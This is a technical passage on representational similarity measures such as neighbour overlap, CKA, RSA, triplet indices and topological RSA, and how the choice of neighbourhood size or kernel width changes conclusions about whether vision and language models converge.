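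CKNNA depends partly on global geometry. Z keeps every neighbour in X at exactly the same distance, but the CKNNA of X and Z is only 0.37 by Huh and colleagues' formula, with the positions centred first and k = 1. This is because the inner product of two close points depends mostly on how far both are from the centre of the cloud. C1 and C2 are 32 and 33 units from the centre in X, so their inner product is 1,056. In Z they are only 8 and 7 units from the centre, so it is 56. Soares and colleagues report a CKNNA of 1 for a similar rearrangement of clusters, in an illustrative example based on Euclidean distance.

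| | X with Y | X with Z |
|---|---|---|
| **Pearson RSA** | 0.995 | 0.15 |
| **CKA** | 0.996 | 0.02 |
| **mKNN and Jaccard, k = 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Cycle-kNN, k = 1** | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| **CKNNA, k = 1** | 0 | 0.37 |

### What the count leaves out

*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) uses neighbour overlap to compare pairs of networks. It represents each neighbourhood as a set of weights, with 1/k for each of the k nearest inputs and zero for all others. The first and k-th neighbours therefore count equally, the (k+1)-th does not count, and the weights do not include distances.

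Neighbour overlap ignores distances, so it can miss changes in relative spacing, as an example from Soares and colleagues shows. Four points lie at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is large, and the last one moves to D + 1. Each point still ranks the other three in the same order, so neighbour overlap is 1 for any k. But the gap between the last two points was twice the gap between the first two, and now the gaps are equal.

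The order within the k also drops out. If an input's three nearest neighbours are a, b and c in one network and c, a and b in the other, the overlap is complete. Some variants put the order back. Klabunde and colleagues describe a rank similarity that gives each shared neighbour the weight

2 / [ (1 + |r − r′|)(r + r′) ],

where r and r′ are its ranks in the two representations, and then divides the total by the largest value possible for that number of shared neighbours. A neighbour ranked first in both gets a weight of 1, one ranked fifth in both gets 0.2, and one ranked first in one and fifth in the other gets 0.07. Because this version looks only at shared neighbours, an input can score 1 with a single shared neighbour out of ten, provided it ranks first in both. Multiplying by the Jaccard overlap, as another variant does, reduces that score to 1/19.

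Z scores 1 because of the third omission, everything beyond the k-th neighbour. If each cluster has more than k members and the gaps between clusters are wider than the clusters themselves, all of an input's k nearest neighbours are in its own cluster. Whole clusters can then move without changing any neighbour set, so the overlap with the original arrangement stays at 1 as long as the clusters remain well apart and keep their internal shape.

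Overlap can stay high after a large rearrangement even when the points don't form separate clusters. Suppose 90 evenly spaced points on a line are divided into three blocks of 30, and the second and third blocks swap places. With k = 2, only five points, all at the ends of blocks, lose one of their two neighbours. The overlap is still 0.97, although a third of the points have moved to the far end of the line and another third to the middle.

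Whether ignoring large distances is a defect depends on the purpose of the comparison. Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap partly because they doubted that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, matters much. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether two networks would retrieve the same images. But neighbour overlap may also fail to show whether an orange is closer to a lemon than to a lorry, because that comparison also involves a large distance.

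### Small changes at the k-th place

The cut-off after the k-th neighbour makes the score sensitive to some very small differences. Suppose an input's tenth and eleventh neighbours are at distances of 5.00 and 5.01 in one network, and the distances are swapped in another. With k = 10, this input's overlap drops from 1 to 0.9, as much as it would if the tenth neighbour had moved to the opposite side of the cloud.

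One such exchange hardly affects an average over a thousand inputs. Exchanges become a problem when many inputs have several candidates at nearly the same distance, which can happen in a dense set. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched about a million Wikipedia images with the vision model DINOv2. The average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbours was 0.906 at k = 1 and 0.888 at k = 10, so a difference of less than 0.02 can decide which images count as neighbours.

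### The chance level

Two unrelated representations still share some neighbours by accident. Each input has n − 1 possible neighbours. If the representations are unrelated, N(i) and N′(i) are two independent random selections of k inputs from these n − 1. Each member of N(i) therefore has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being in N′(i). With k members, the expected number of shared neighbours is k²/(n − 1), and dividing by k gives

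chance level = k/(n − 1).

For k = 10 and n = 1,024, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. In the nine-point example with k = 1, it is 1/8. The score of 0 for X and Y is therefore below chance, but a random rearrangement of so few inputs would often score 0 too.

The formula does not include the number of units in the networks. Layers with 400 and 4,000 units produce different distances, but in both cases the measure keeps only a ranking of the same n − 1 inputs. If the networks are unrelated, no input is more likely than another to be near the top of both rankings, however wide the layers are. CKA between unrelated networks does rise with width, because chance correlations between units add up. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues with unrelated random data, CKA approached 0.8 when the layers had many more units than there were inputs, while mKNN stayed below 0.1.

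Gröger and colleagues give the variance of the number of shared neighbours for one input. If inputs vary independently, then with k = 10 and n = 1,024 the average score of unrelated representations has a standard deviation of about 0.001. A score of 0.02 would therefore be about ten standard deviations above chance, even though it means only one shared neighbour for every five inputs. Koepke and colleagues warn against treating a large multiple of the chance level as strong agreement.

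The formula k/(n − 1) applies to one comparison between two layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which tends to exceed k/(n − 1) even for unrelated models. The formula also does not apply to cycle-kNN. Unrelated representations complete k²/(n − 1) round trips per input on average, so the cycle-kNN score can be almost 0.1 by chance at k = 10 and n = 1,024.

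### Ties, distances and hubs

If several inputs are equally far away, the k nearest may not be well defined. Soares and colleagues compared the vectors of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with the vectors of their text labels. There are only 1,000 labels, so 50 images share each text vector, and each image has 49 others at a distance of zero on the text side. Even if an image's ten nearest neighbours in the image network are all in the correct class, breaking the ties on the text side at random gives an expected overlap of only 10/49, or about 0.20. Soares and colleagues computed the score in batches of 1,000, and random batches of that size remove most of these duplicates.

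The rule for breaking ties can determine the score. If all inputs are equally far apart in both representations, always taking the lowest-numbered inputs first gives a perfect score of 1, while choosing at random gives the chance level on average. The definition in *From Plato to Aristotle* includes a fixed rule, but the derivation of the chance level requires random choices or no ties. Near-duplicates can also raise the overlap without revealing much about the networks, because almost any network will place two copies of the same photograph side by side. Koepke and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their larger image sets.

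The choice of distance also affects the neighbours. Of the points (1, 1) and (10, 0), the first is nearer to (1, 0) by Euclidean distance, but the second is nearer by cosine similarity because it lies in the same direction as (1, 0). Scaling every vector to length one makes the two measures give the same neighbours, because then |x − y|² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y). Huh and colleagues do this after capping the most extreme values.

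Ranking neighbours by inner product without rescaling is riskier. In the test where Soares and colleagues displaced 2% of the points, both CKA and neighbour overlap fell close to zero. They attribute the drop in overlap to the inner product. A very long vector has a large inner product with every vector that points roughly the same way, so one outlier can enter many neighbour lists. With Euclidean distance, the displaced points would drop out of the other points' lists. The 98% of inputs that did not move would keep about 98% of their neighbours, for an overlap of roughly 0.96.

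Milder hubs also occur without any outliers. *GICDM* (2026) reports that in DINOv2's representation of ImageNet, the 1% of images that appear most often in other images' five-nearest-neighbour lists appear there more than four times as often as the average image, while 10% of images appear in none.

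## How the neighbourhood size k changes the question

Increasing k brings more distant inputs into neighbour overlap, but it doesn't turn the score into a global measure like RSA or CKA. The score still counts only the inputs that appear on both neighbour lists. At k = n − 1, each list contains every other input, so any two representations score 1.

### The whole curve for nine points

With nine inputs, k can run from 1 to 8, and the chance level k/(n − 1) is k/8.

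| k | Chance level | X with Y | X with Z | X with Y, corrected | X with Z, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 | −0.14 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | −0.60 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.78 | −0.33 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |

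The last two columns correct for chance. If Q(k) is the overlap at k, the corrected score is

R(k) = [ Q(k) − k/(n − 1) ] / [ 1 − k/(n − 1) ],

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 on average for unrelated representations. At k = n − 1 it is 0/0 and has no value.

For X and Z, the lists at k = 1 and k = 2 stay inside the input's own cluster, which the swap left intact. From k = 3 they also include inputs from the next-nearest cluster, which differs between X and Z. If the inputs are photographs of dogs, cats and lorries, a dog's list continues with cats in X and with lorries in Z. At k = 5 each list holds the two other dogs and all of one other cluster, so only two of the five entries match.

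As k grows, the corrected score falls from 1 through 0 to −0.6. It is 0 at k = 4 because it averages complete agreement about the dog's own cluster with complete disagreement about the next one. Someone who computed the score only at k = 4 would conclude that X and Z are unrelated.

The overlap rises after k = 5 only because longer lists drawn from the same eight inputs must share more entries. At k = 6, two lists must have at least four entries in common, and the lists from X and Z have exactly four. The overlaps of 0.40, 0.67 and 0.86 at k = 5, 6 and 7 are the lowest possible. Because a raw overlap as high as 0.86 can occur without any agreement, the correction matters most when k is a large share of n.

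The curve for X and Y jumps from 0 at k = 1 to 1 at k = 2 because the overlap at k = 1 depends on the order of points within a cluster, while at k = 2 it depends only on which points belong to the cluster. The curve dips wherever the neighbour list ends partway through a cluster, since the order of that cluster's points then determines which of them are included. The overlap returns to 1 at k = 5, where the list again ends at a cluster boundary.

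At the right-hand end of the curve, where k is large, the score is easier to interpret by looking at the farthest inputs. An input's k nearest neighbours are all the other inputs except the n − 1 − k farthest, so the overlap between the near lists determines the overlap between the far lists, and the two scores are equal after correction for chance. R(7) therefore measures how often two representations agree on each input's single farthest input, corrected for chance. X and Z never agree, so their score is (0 − 1/8)/(1 − 1/8) = −0.14. X and Y agree only for the three members of cluster C, so their score is 0.24.

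### Why a large k is not RSA or CKA

Suppose cluster C in X moves any distance to the right. For each input, the order of all the others by distance stays the same, so the overlap with the original is 1 at every k. As C moves farther away, CKA drops towards 0.89 and Pearson RSA towards 0.90, because both depend on the size of the distances. Shi and colleagues prove that CKA can fall much further, close to zero, under a distortion that stretches all distances but keeps their order, if the inputs vary along few directions relative to the number of inputs.

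Neighbour overlap also ranks the other inputs separately for each input, by how close they are to it. So unlike RSA, it never compares the distance between two dogs with the distance between two lorries, whatever the value of k.

### Curves from dimension-reduction research

Researchers who draw high-dimensional data in two dimensions faced the problem of choosing k much earlier. Chen and Buja (2008), in *Local Multidimensional Scaling for Nonlinear Dimension Reduction, Graph Drawing and Proximity Analysis*, computed a neighbour-agreement score for the whole drawing and for each point, to find where a drawing misrepresents the data. A pointwise score would help here too. At k = 3, the inputs in cluster A score 1 in the comparison of X with Y, and those in B and C score 0.67.

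Their score, the local continuity meta-criterion, subtracts the chance level from the overlap without rescaling:

LCMC(k) = Q(k) − k/(n − 1).

Its maximum therefore falls as k grows, from 0.875 at k = 1 to 0.125 at k = 7 in the nine-point example. R(k) divides by this maximum, which makes values at different k comparable.

Lee and Verleysen expressed these scores in terms of a single co-ranking matrix. The entry in row r and column s is the number of ordered pairs (i, j) in which j is i's r-th nearest neighbour in the first representation and its s-th nearest in the second. If the rankings are identical, all nonzero entries lie on the diagonal. Q(k) is the sum of the top-left k × k block divided by kn, which equals the neighbour overlap.

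For X and Y, all entries lie on the diagonal or one step from it, because no neighbour's rank changes by more than one. For X and Z, ranks 1 and 2 are on the diagonal, but neighbours ranked 3 to 5 in either representation are ranked 6 to 8 in the other. The matrix therefore shows the information from the two curves in one place.

Lee and Verleysen also proposed using the data to set the boundary between local and global. They place it at k_max, the k at which LCMC is highest. Averaging Q(k) from 1 to k_max gives a local score, and averaging it from k_max to n − 1 gives a global one. For Z, k_max is 1, the local score is 1 and the global score is 0.76. For Y, k_max is 2 and the scores are 0.5 and 0.93. The global score averages overlaps without correcting for chance, so even unrelated representations would get 0.56 with k_max = 1, and Z's 0.76 is weaker evidence of global agreement than it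 appears.

A later approach replaces the split with a weighted area under the corrected curve. *Perplexity-free Parametric t-SNE* (2020) gives the formula as

AUC = Σ R(k)/k ÷ Σ 1/k,

with both sums running from k = 1 to n − 2. The weights 1/k amount to drawing k on a logarithmic scale, so small neighbourhoods count most. *GroupEnc* (2023), which presents a method for preserving large-scale structure in drawings, uses this area as its local score and the area on an ordinary scale as its global score.

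| | X with Y | X with Z |
|---|---|---|
| **Logarithmic scale (1/k weights)** | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| **Ordinary scale (equal weights)** | 0.62 | 0.20 |

The two areas come from the same curves but rank Y and Z in opposite order. Using every k therefore still involves a choice of scale, which is made through the weights and is easier to overlook there.

Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues (2011), in *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?*, object that k sets both which neighbours matter and which errors count, since only moves across the k-th place lower the score. In their example, evenly spaced points in a row trade places with the point beside them. No rank changes by more than four, yet for every k some neighbour crosses the k-th place.

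They replace k with two thresholds, one for how near a neighbour must be to matter and one for how large a change in rank to tolerate. With a tolerance of one rank, Y would match X perfectly at every scale, but Z would not because some of its ranks change by five. This seems an improvement for anyone who thinks small reorderings are noise, though it requires justifying two numbers instead of one.

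### Triplets and quadruplets

Soares and colleagues propose replacing CKA with a triplet similarity index (TSI), which also avoids the choice of k. TSI is the share of triplets i, j, l for which two representations agree on whether i is closer to j or to l. Their quadruplet similarity index (QSI) measures the same kind of agreement over four different inputs, comparing the distance from i to j with the distance from l to m. A tie counts as agreement only if both representations have it.

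Unrelated representations agree on about half of such questions, as two coins would. More exactly, if p and q are the probabilities of a tie in the two representations, the expected score is

pq + ½(1 − p)(1 − q),

which is ½ when ties are rare. It doesn't depend on n or on the width of the layers. The repeated text labels in ImageNet, which upset neighbour overlap so badly, hardly matter here. A triplet ties on the text side only if j and l have the same label, which happens for about one random triplet in a thousand.

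Soares and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, TSI = 1 if and only if neighbour overlap (mKNN) is 1 at every k from 1 to n − 2. If TSI = 1, every triplet agrees, so each input ranks the others identically in both representations and all the neighbour lists match. Conversely, if an input's lists match at k = 1 and k = 2, the neighbour added at the second step must be the same, and so on down the ranking. After n − 2 steps only one neighbour is left to place, so checking k = n − 1 adds nothing.

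Below perfect agreement there is an upper bound:

TSI ≤ [ 2 / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) ] × Σ k · mKNN(k), with k from 1 to n − 2.

We can turn one ranking of an input's neighbours into the other by swapping adjacent entries. If each swap corrects one pair that was in the wrong order, the number of swaps equals the number of triplets in disagreement for that input. A swap between places k and k + 1 replaces one member of the list of length k and leaves the lists of other lengths unchanged. So the number of missing neighbours, added up over all k, can't exceed the number of triplets in disagreement.

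For X and Y the bound is 25/28, or 0.89, and TSI reaches it exactly. For X and Z the bound is 0.68 and TSI is 0.61.

| | X with Y | X with Z |
|---|---|---|
| **TSI** | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| **QSI** | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Both indices agree with RSA and CKA on the nine points, despite the theorem about neighbours, because each term in the sum is multiplied by k. With n = 1,024, the weights for k = 1 to 10 add up to 55 out of 522,753, so losing every neighbour in all ten lists would by itself lower the bound by about 0.0001. Soares and colleagues present TSI as a check on neighbourhoods at all scales at once. That is true of a perfect score, but an imperfect score mostly reflects the middle and far parts of each ranking.

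Two representations can have a perfect TSI and still disagree on some distance comparisons. In the earlier example with points at 0, 1, D and D + 2, moving the last point to D + 1 leaves TSI at 1, but QSI is only 1/3. Four points allow three comparisons between separate pairs, and in two of them the unequal distances become equal. QSI reflects this change because it compares distances that have no input in common.

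QSI is in fact close to a version of RSA. If one compares the two full lists of distances with Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs in the same order, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, the result is

[4/(n + 1)] × TSI + [(n − 3)/(n + 1)] × QSI.

At n = 1,024 the second weight is 99.6%. Both indices are practical to use because they can be estimated from random samples. Soares and colleagues give a bound showing that 18,445 triplets are enough to estimate TSI to within 0.01 with 95% probability, however many inputs there are.

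### The same k in a larger set

Now suppose n grows, so that each cluster in the example has 300 members instead of three. With k = 2, overlap depends on which two of the 299 other members of its cluster are closest to each point, and no longer on which points belong to which cluster. Checking cluster membership would take k = 299.

Adding inputs at a fixed k shrinks the neighbourhood. The ten nearest of 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, and the ten nearest of a million are the closest 0.001%. In Koepke and colleagues' data, the average cosine similarity between a Wikipedia image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 rose from 0.80 to 0.91 when the pool grew from 1,024 images to about a million. For the captions, represented in the language model OpenLLaMA, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

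If k grows in proportion to n, the neighbourhood always covers the same fraction of the sample. When k is 1% of n, for example, the overlap estimates how much of the closest 1% in one representation is also in the closest 1% in the other. A larger sample makes the estimate steadier but doesn't change the quantity being estimated, which is a reason to report k/n beside k.

The overlap also depends on the makeup of the set. When Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of vision models on ImageNet, it was between 0.48 and 0.68 with one image per class, and between 0.73 and 0.82 with twenty. With twenty, each image has nineteen others of its own class to fill the ten neighbour places, and the models easily agree on those. With one, all ten neighbours come from other classes, so the models have to agree on finer differences in similarity.

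### *Back into Plato's Cave*

Koepke and colleagues tested the claim that vision and language models converge by increasing n. Huh and colleagues had based that claim on 1,024 image–caption pairs and k = 10. Koepke and colleagues kept the same pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in two much larger pools, one of about a million captioned Wikipedia images and one of 15 million captioned web images. They used the pair of layers that agreed best on the original set.

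| Pool | k = 10 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

At k = 10, the average number of shared neighbours per input fell from 1.35 to 0.08 as the pool grew. With k set to n/100 (150,000 neighbours in the largest pool), the overlap stayed about the same. Even without new data, the first row suggests that agreement is lower in smaller neighbourhoods, since agreement at k = 1 is less than half that at k = 10.

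Overlap might be harder to achieve in a large pool for any pair of models, so the controls are important. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the nearest caption for 59% to 62% of inputs at every pool size up to a million. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on the nearest image for 35% to 45%. Models from one family are a generous control because they share most of their training. But agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP, a vision model with a different kind of training, also fell much less as the pool grew than agreement between vision and language models did, though it started from a lower level.

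Several other explanations failed as well. The drop remained when Koepke and colleagues

- chose the best layers afresh for each pool size;
- replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words, which raised the scores but didn't stop the decline;
- switched to larger models or to other vision and language models;
- paired text with video or audio, in pools of up to 100,000.

They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. In a vision model, the nearest neighbour of a photograph may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model the nearest caption may be about the same make of car. A small pool may contain neither, so the nearest neighbour in both models is whatever car there is. On this reading, the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found at k = 10 was already coarse, because 10 out of 1,024 is about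 1%.

The argument about scale is convincing, but the split between shared categories and unshared details is less clear-cut in the follow-up on ImageNet, where class labels allow separate scores for each level. Koepke and colleagues compared the RSA score between vision and language models with the score between two vision models. Across all pairs of images, the cross-modal score was 51–58% of the vision score. Within single classes, where only details are left, it was 77–85%. For class averages, the cross-modal score was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. So relative agreement doesn't fall steadily from coarse to fine, and most of the shortfall seems to arise when individual images from different classes are ranked together.

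### More than one caption per image

The pool can also grow unevenly. Koepke and colleagues added generated images to a set of text prompts until each prompt had twelve. Overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, although CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. An image's nearest neighbours were now other images for the same prompt, while the prompt's nearest neighbours were still different prompts. Setting k to n/100 didn't help, because images and prompts still differed in density.

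Their remedy lets k vary. For each query, they fix a radius in each representation equal to the distance to its k-th neighbour in the original small set. As the pool grows, they collect everything within that radius, count all images of one prompt as a single item, and divide the number of items the two collections share by the number in their union. This score stayed stable, which suggests that the tenfold drop came from how neighbours were counted and not from the representations.

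### A reply about scale

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the collapse is at least partly a change of scale. Their main tool is a theorem about how many of an input's k nearest neighbours in the first representation are replaced in the second. If distances in the second representation vary independently from one candidate neighbour to the next, there is a cut-off distance at which the expected number of neighbours that leave the set equals the expected number that enter it. If that number is κ, the expected number of replaced neighbours is within √(κ/2) of κ. For κ = 8, it is between 6 and 10.

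Only inputs near the boundary are likely to cross it, unless the two representations differ greatly. As n grows with k fixed, the boundary moves inward, so the count depends on how the two models represent ever shorter distances. The same two models can therefore agree well at n = 1,024 and badly at n = 1,000,000.

To measure the effect, they computed overlap at k = 10 on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. For fifteen pairs of a vision and a language model, the median fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The speed of the decline depended on the kind of pair:

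| Pair of models | Slope | Change in overlap when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (chance) | −1.00 | −50% |
| Vision and language | −0.57 | −33% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | −14% |
| Same language model, different random starts | −0.01 | −1% |

The slope comes from plotting the logarithm of the overlap against the logarithm of n. Chance accounts for part of the decline in overlap between vision and language, since the chance level is 0.039 at n = 256. After correcting for chance, the median falls from about 0.054 to 0.008, which is a sevenfold decline instead of an elevenfold one.

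When Shi and colleagues held k/n constant, the medians for k = 100 were within 4% of those for k = 10. For k = 1 the difference reached 19%, so very small k doesn't follow the rule as closely. A second experiment replaced the language models with sentence encoders, models trained to turn a whole sentence into one vector. It passed a stability test for k = 10 and k = 100 that they had fixed in advance. They had also planned to test whether the crossing theorem predicts overlap on new data, but none of their methods for estimating the necessary quantities passed a preliminary check, so they did not run it.

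They also conjecture that, as n grows without limit at fixed k, overlap tends to 1 if two representations agree up to a local change of scale. It should tend to 0 if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together, as might happen with different photographs that have nearly the same caption. Other smooth cases should fall in between. The decline in overlap between vision and language fits the second case, but the conjecture has not been proved.

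Both groups find stable overlap at constant k/n, and Koepke and colleagues had already described fixed k as an increasingly fine test as n grows, so the two groups disagree less than the word "reply" suggests. Moving to a finer scale can change the score, but models that also agree at that scale will still score high, as the last row of the table shows. The collapse is therefore good evidence that vision and language models differ in their finest neighbourhoods, but it isn't evidence against their agreement on the closest 1%. Which scale matters for convergence depends on what the hypothesis was supposed to mean.

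### Sweeping k at a fixed n

Gröger and colleagues kept the 1,024 pairs and raised k from 10 to 100. For each k, they correlated the overlap between vision and language models with the language models' capability, before and after calibrating the overlap scores against shuffled pairings.

| k | Share of inputs | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
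| 50 | 5% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration hardly changes the correlation, which falls only slightly as k grows. But a correlation measures how consistently the score rises with capability, not how much it rises. In the plots, the rise is clearest at k = 10, while at k = 100 the overlap levels off for the larger models even before calibration. For cycle-kNN, the round-trip variant, the calibrated correlation drops more, from 0.85 to 0.74.

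Gröger and colleagues infer that greater capability improves agreement mainly at the finest scale, which in their sweep is 1% of the inputs. In the pool of a million, Koepke and colleagues found that the trend with capability disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = n/100. Together, these results suggest that more capable language models agree better with vision models about roughly the closest 1% of inputs, with less improvement in much wider neighbourhoods and none visible in much narrower ones. The exact neighbourhood size at which the trend fades is still uncertain, because the evidence for narrow neighbourhoods comes only from comparisons with DINOv2, whereas Gröger and colleagues used five families of vision models.

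## Other ways to set the scale: kernel width, thresholds and neighbour graphs

Neighbour overlap lets the researcher choose a scale but ignores the distances within it, while RSA and linear CKA use distances but have no adjustable scale. Several measures are designed to use distances at a chosen scale, either by weighting some distances more than others or by adding distances to a list of neighbours.

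### CKA with a Gaussian kernel

Gaussian CKA uses the same formula as linear CKA, but each table contains

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σ²)

in place of inner products. An entry is 1 for two inputs at the same point, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The curve is steepest at σ, so the score responds most to changes in distances of about that size and hardly at all to changes in much shorter or much longer ones. Kornblith and colleagues set σ as a fraction of the median distance, so that uniform rescaling leaves the score unchanged. In most of their experiments Gaussian and linear CKA gave similar results.

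Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA as σ grows. When u is small, exp(−u) is close to 1 − u, so for large σ every entry of the kernel matrix is close to 1 − dᵢⱼ²/2σ². Centring removes the constant 1 and turns −½dᵢⱼ² into the centred inner products of linear CKA. The remaining factor 1/σ² cancels between the numerator and denominator of CKA. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, states as a theorem that the gap between the two scores shrinks in proportion to 1/σ², with σ measured in median distances. The kernel width needed depends on the data's eccentricity, the largest distance divided by the median. For the nine points in X this is 63/30, or 2.1, so σ has to be well above two medians before Gaussian CKA behaves like linear CKA. A single distant outlier would raise the eccentricity.

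A very small σ is also a problem, because it pushes CKA toward 1 for any two representations, as long as neither maps two inputs to the same point. Every off-diagonal entry goes to zero while the diagonal stays at 1, so both tables approach the identity matrix.

The nine points show the whole range. The last two columns use the unbiased version of CKA, which sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match.

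| σ | X with Y | X with Z | X with Y, no diagonal | X with Z, no diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 30 (the median) | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| very large | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −0.04 |

At σ = 1 the kernel covers distances inside a cluster, and Z scores higher, as it does with neighbour overlap at k = 1. At σ = 10 the score depends on little except which inputs share a cluster, which is the same in all three versions. From σ = 30 upwards it depends mainly on how the clusters are arranged. So σ can set the scale as k does, but the diagonal of the kernel matrix obscures this when σ is small, because nearly all of the 0.79 for Y comes from each input's similarity to itself.

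Tavares, Ayres and Smaragdis (2024), in *Measuring similarity between embedding spaces using induced neighborhood graphs*, found the same problem with artificial clusters. At σ = 0.01, CKA was 1.00 for all four of their altered datasets, including one where noise had scrambled the points inside each cluster enough to reduce an overlap score based on five neighbours to 0.03. They conclude that σ is harder to tune than k. That is plausible, but they report only two widths, 0.01 and 3. The first was evidently too narrow to reach even the nearest neighbours, and a width in between might have worked.

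### The null result at σ = 0.1

Gröger and colleagues varied the kernel width σ in their comparison of vision and language models to find the scale at which the models agree. At σ = 0.1, the raw scores were near 1.

| σ | After calibration |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About zero, and not significant for most pairs of models |
| 0.5 | Significant; rises with the language model's capability, then levels off and dips slightly for the largest models |
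| 2 and 5 | Significant, but the trend with capability flattens |

Neighbour overlap stayed above chance at every k they tried. They infer from the contrast that the models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. The first row is weak evidence that the models disagree on how close the inputs are.

Calibration can in principle make a score informative even when it is close to 1 for every pair. Each table is the identity plus a small off-diagonal part, so shuffling the inputs of one representation changes the score only through the product of the two off-diagonal parts. If those parts agree at all, the true pairing should score higher than the shuffled ones, however small the entries are. For example, the tables for X and Z at σ = 0.2 are practically identical, and most shuffles would score slightly lower.

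In practice the entries can be too small to matter. In Koepke and colleagues' pool of 1,024, nearest-neighbour similarities averaged 0.80 for images and 0.50 for captions. If the vectors have length one, the squared distances are 0.4 and 1. At σ = 0.1 the kernel entries are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻²², and their product is about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen digits, so adding that product to a diagonal sum of about 1,000 changes nothing. Longer vectors would make the entries even smaller. Only near-duplicates could affect the score, which would then depend on a handful of pairs. At σ = 0.5 the same entries are 0.45 and 0.14.

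A local kernel responds to which inputs are neighbours as well as to their distances, because two tables with large entries in the same places will correlate even if the sizes of those entries differ. The models do share some neighbours, so the kernel should have shown at least some similarity, but at σ = 0.1 it showed almost none. The likelier explanation is that the measure no longer discriminates at this width. Gröger and colleagues could still be right about local distances, but a fairer test would compare distances only among the neighbours that two models share, as You and colleagues do.

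### Topological RSA

Two thresholds do a similar job to σ without a diagonal to get in the way. Lin and Kriegeskorte modify RSA by passing every distance d through

GT(d) = 0 if d ≤ l; (d − l)/(u − l) if l < d < u; 1 if d ≥ u.

Distances below the lower threshold l count as zero, those above the upper threshold u all count as equally large, and those in between remain graded. Setting l to zero and u to the maximum distance gives the ordinary distance matrix, apart from a constant factor. As l and u get closer to each other, the result approaches a graph that shows only whether two inputs are neighbours. When l and u meet, they form a single hard threshold, and raising it from the smallest distance to the largest gives the sequence of graphs that persistent homology uses.

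For the nine points, a hard threshold followed by a Pearson correlation gives:

| Inputs count as neighbours below | X with Y | X with Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.09 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | −0.33 |
| No threshold (ordinary RSA) | 0.995 | 0.15 |

The pattern resembles the one for σ. At a threshold of 1.5, the graph links only the closest pair in each cluster, and A3 has no neighbour. A k-nearest-neighbour rule would always give it one.

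Lin and Kriegeskorte first replace the distances with their ranks and set l and u as percentiles, so that brains and networks with different units are comparable. They also propose a variant based on geodesic distances, the lengths of the shortest paths through the resulting graph. In a simulation, 40 points lay on a figure of eight that was either flat or bent, and its two strands either met in the middle or narrowly missed each other. Ordinary distance matrices grouped the four shapes by bending and barely reflected whether the strands met. Thresholding with l = 0 and u = 0.075 revealed both differences. Geodesic distances were the most sensitive to the crossing, because a small gap in the middle removes a shortcut and lengthens the paths between many pairs of points.

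The brain-scan test used recordings from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. For each of eight visual regions in one person, Lin and Kriegeskorte computed the transformed matrix, then guessed the region by finding the closest of the regional matrices averaged over the other 23 people. The best setting put l at the 40th percentile and u at the 65th, but many others did about as well. Settings close to a neighbour graph and settings close to the full distance matrix did not differ significantly (p = 0.43).

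Settings with both thresholds low, which keep only the closest neighbours, did worse than both of these groups (p = 0.005 each) and worse than intermediate settings (p = 0.045). The last result is weak because five groups allow ten possible comparisons.

In a second test, Lin and Kriegeskorte tried to identify which layer of an image classifier a matrix came from, using ten copies of the network trained from different random starts. At low noise, graph-like and distance-like settings again did equally well. When they added more noise to the distances, the settings that kept more of the distance information did better. This weakens one of the reasons for using thresholds, that they might suppress noise.

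They conclude that topological RSA identified regions and layers as well as ordinary RSA did, but no better. They had hypothesized that large distances vary idiosyncratically between individuals. If that variation were mostly a nuisance, removing it should have improved identification. In these data it seems to have been redundant, since roughly the middle third of the distances was enough to tell the regions apart.

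### Manifold-approximated kernel alignment

A threshold applies the same distance to every input. The alternative is to keep k neighbours for each input and weight them by distance. Islam and colleagues do this in manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), with weights borrowed from UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data:

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − mᵢ)/σᵢ) if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i, and 0 otherwise.

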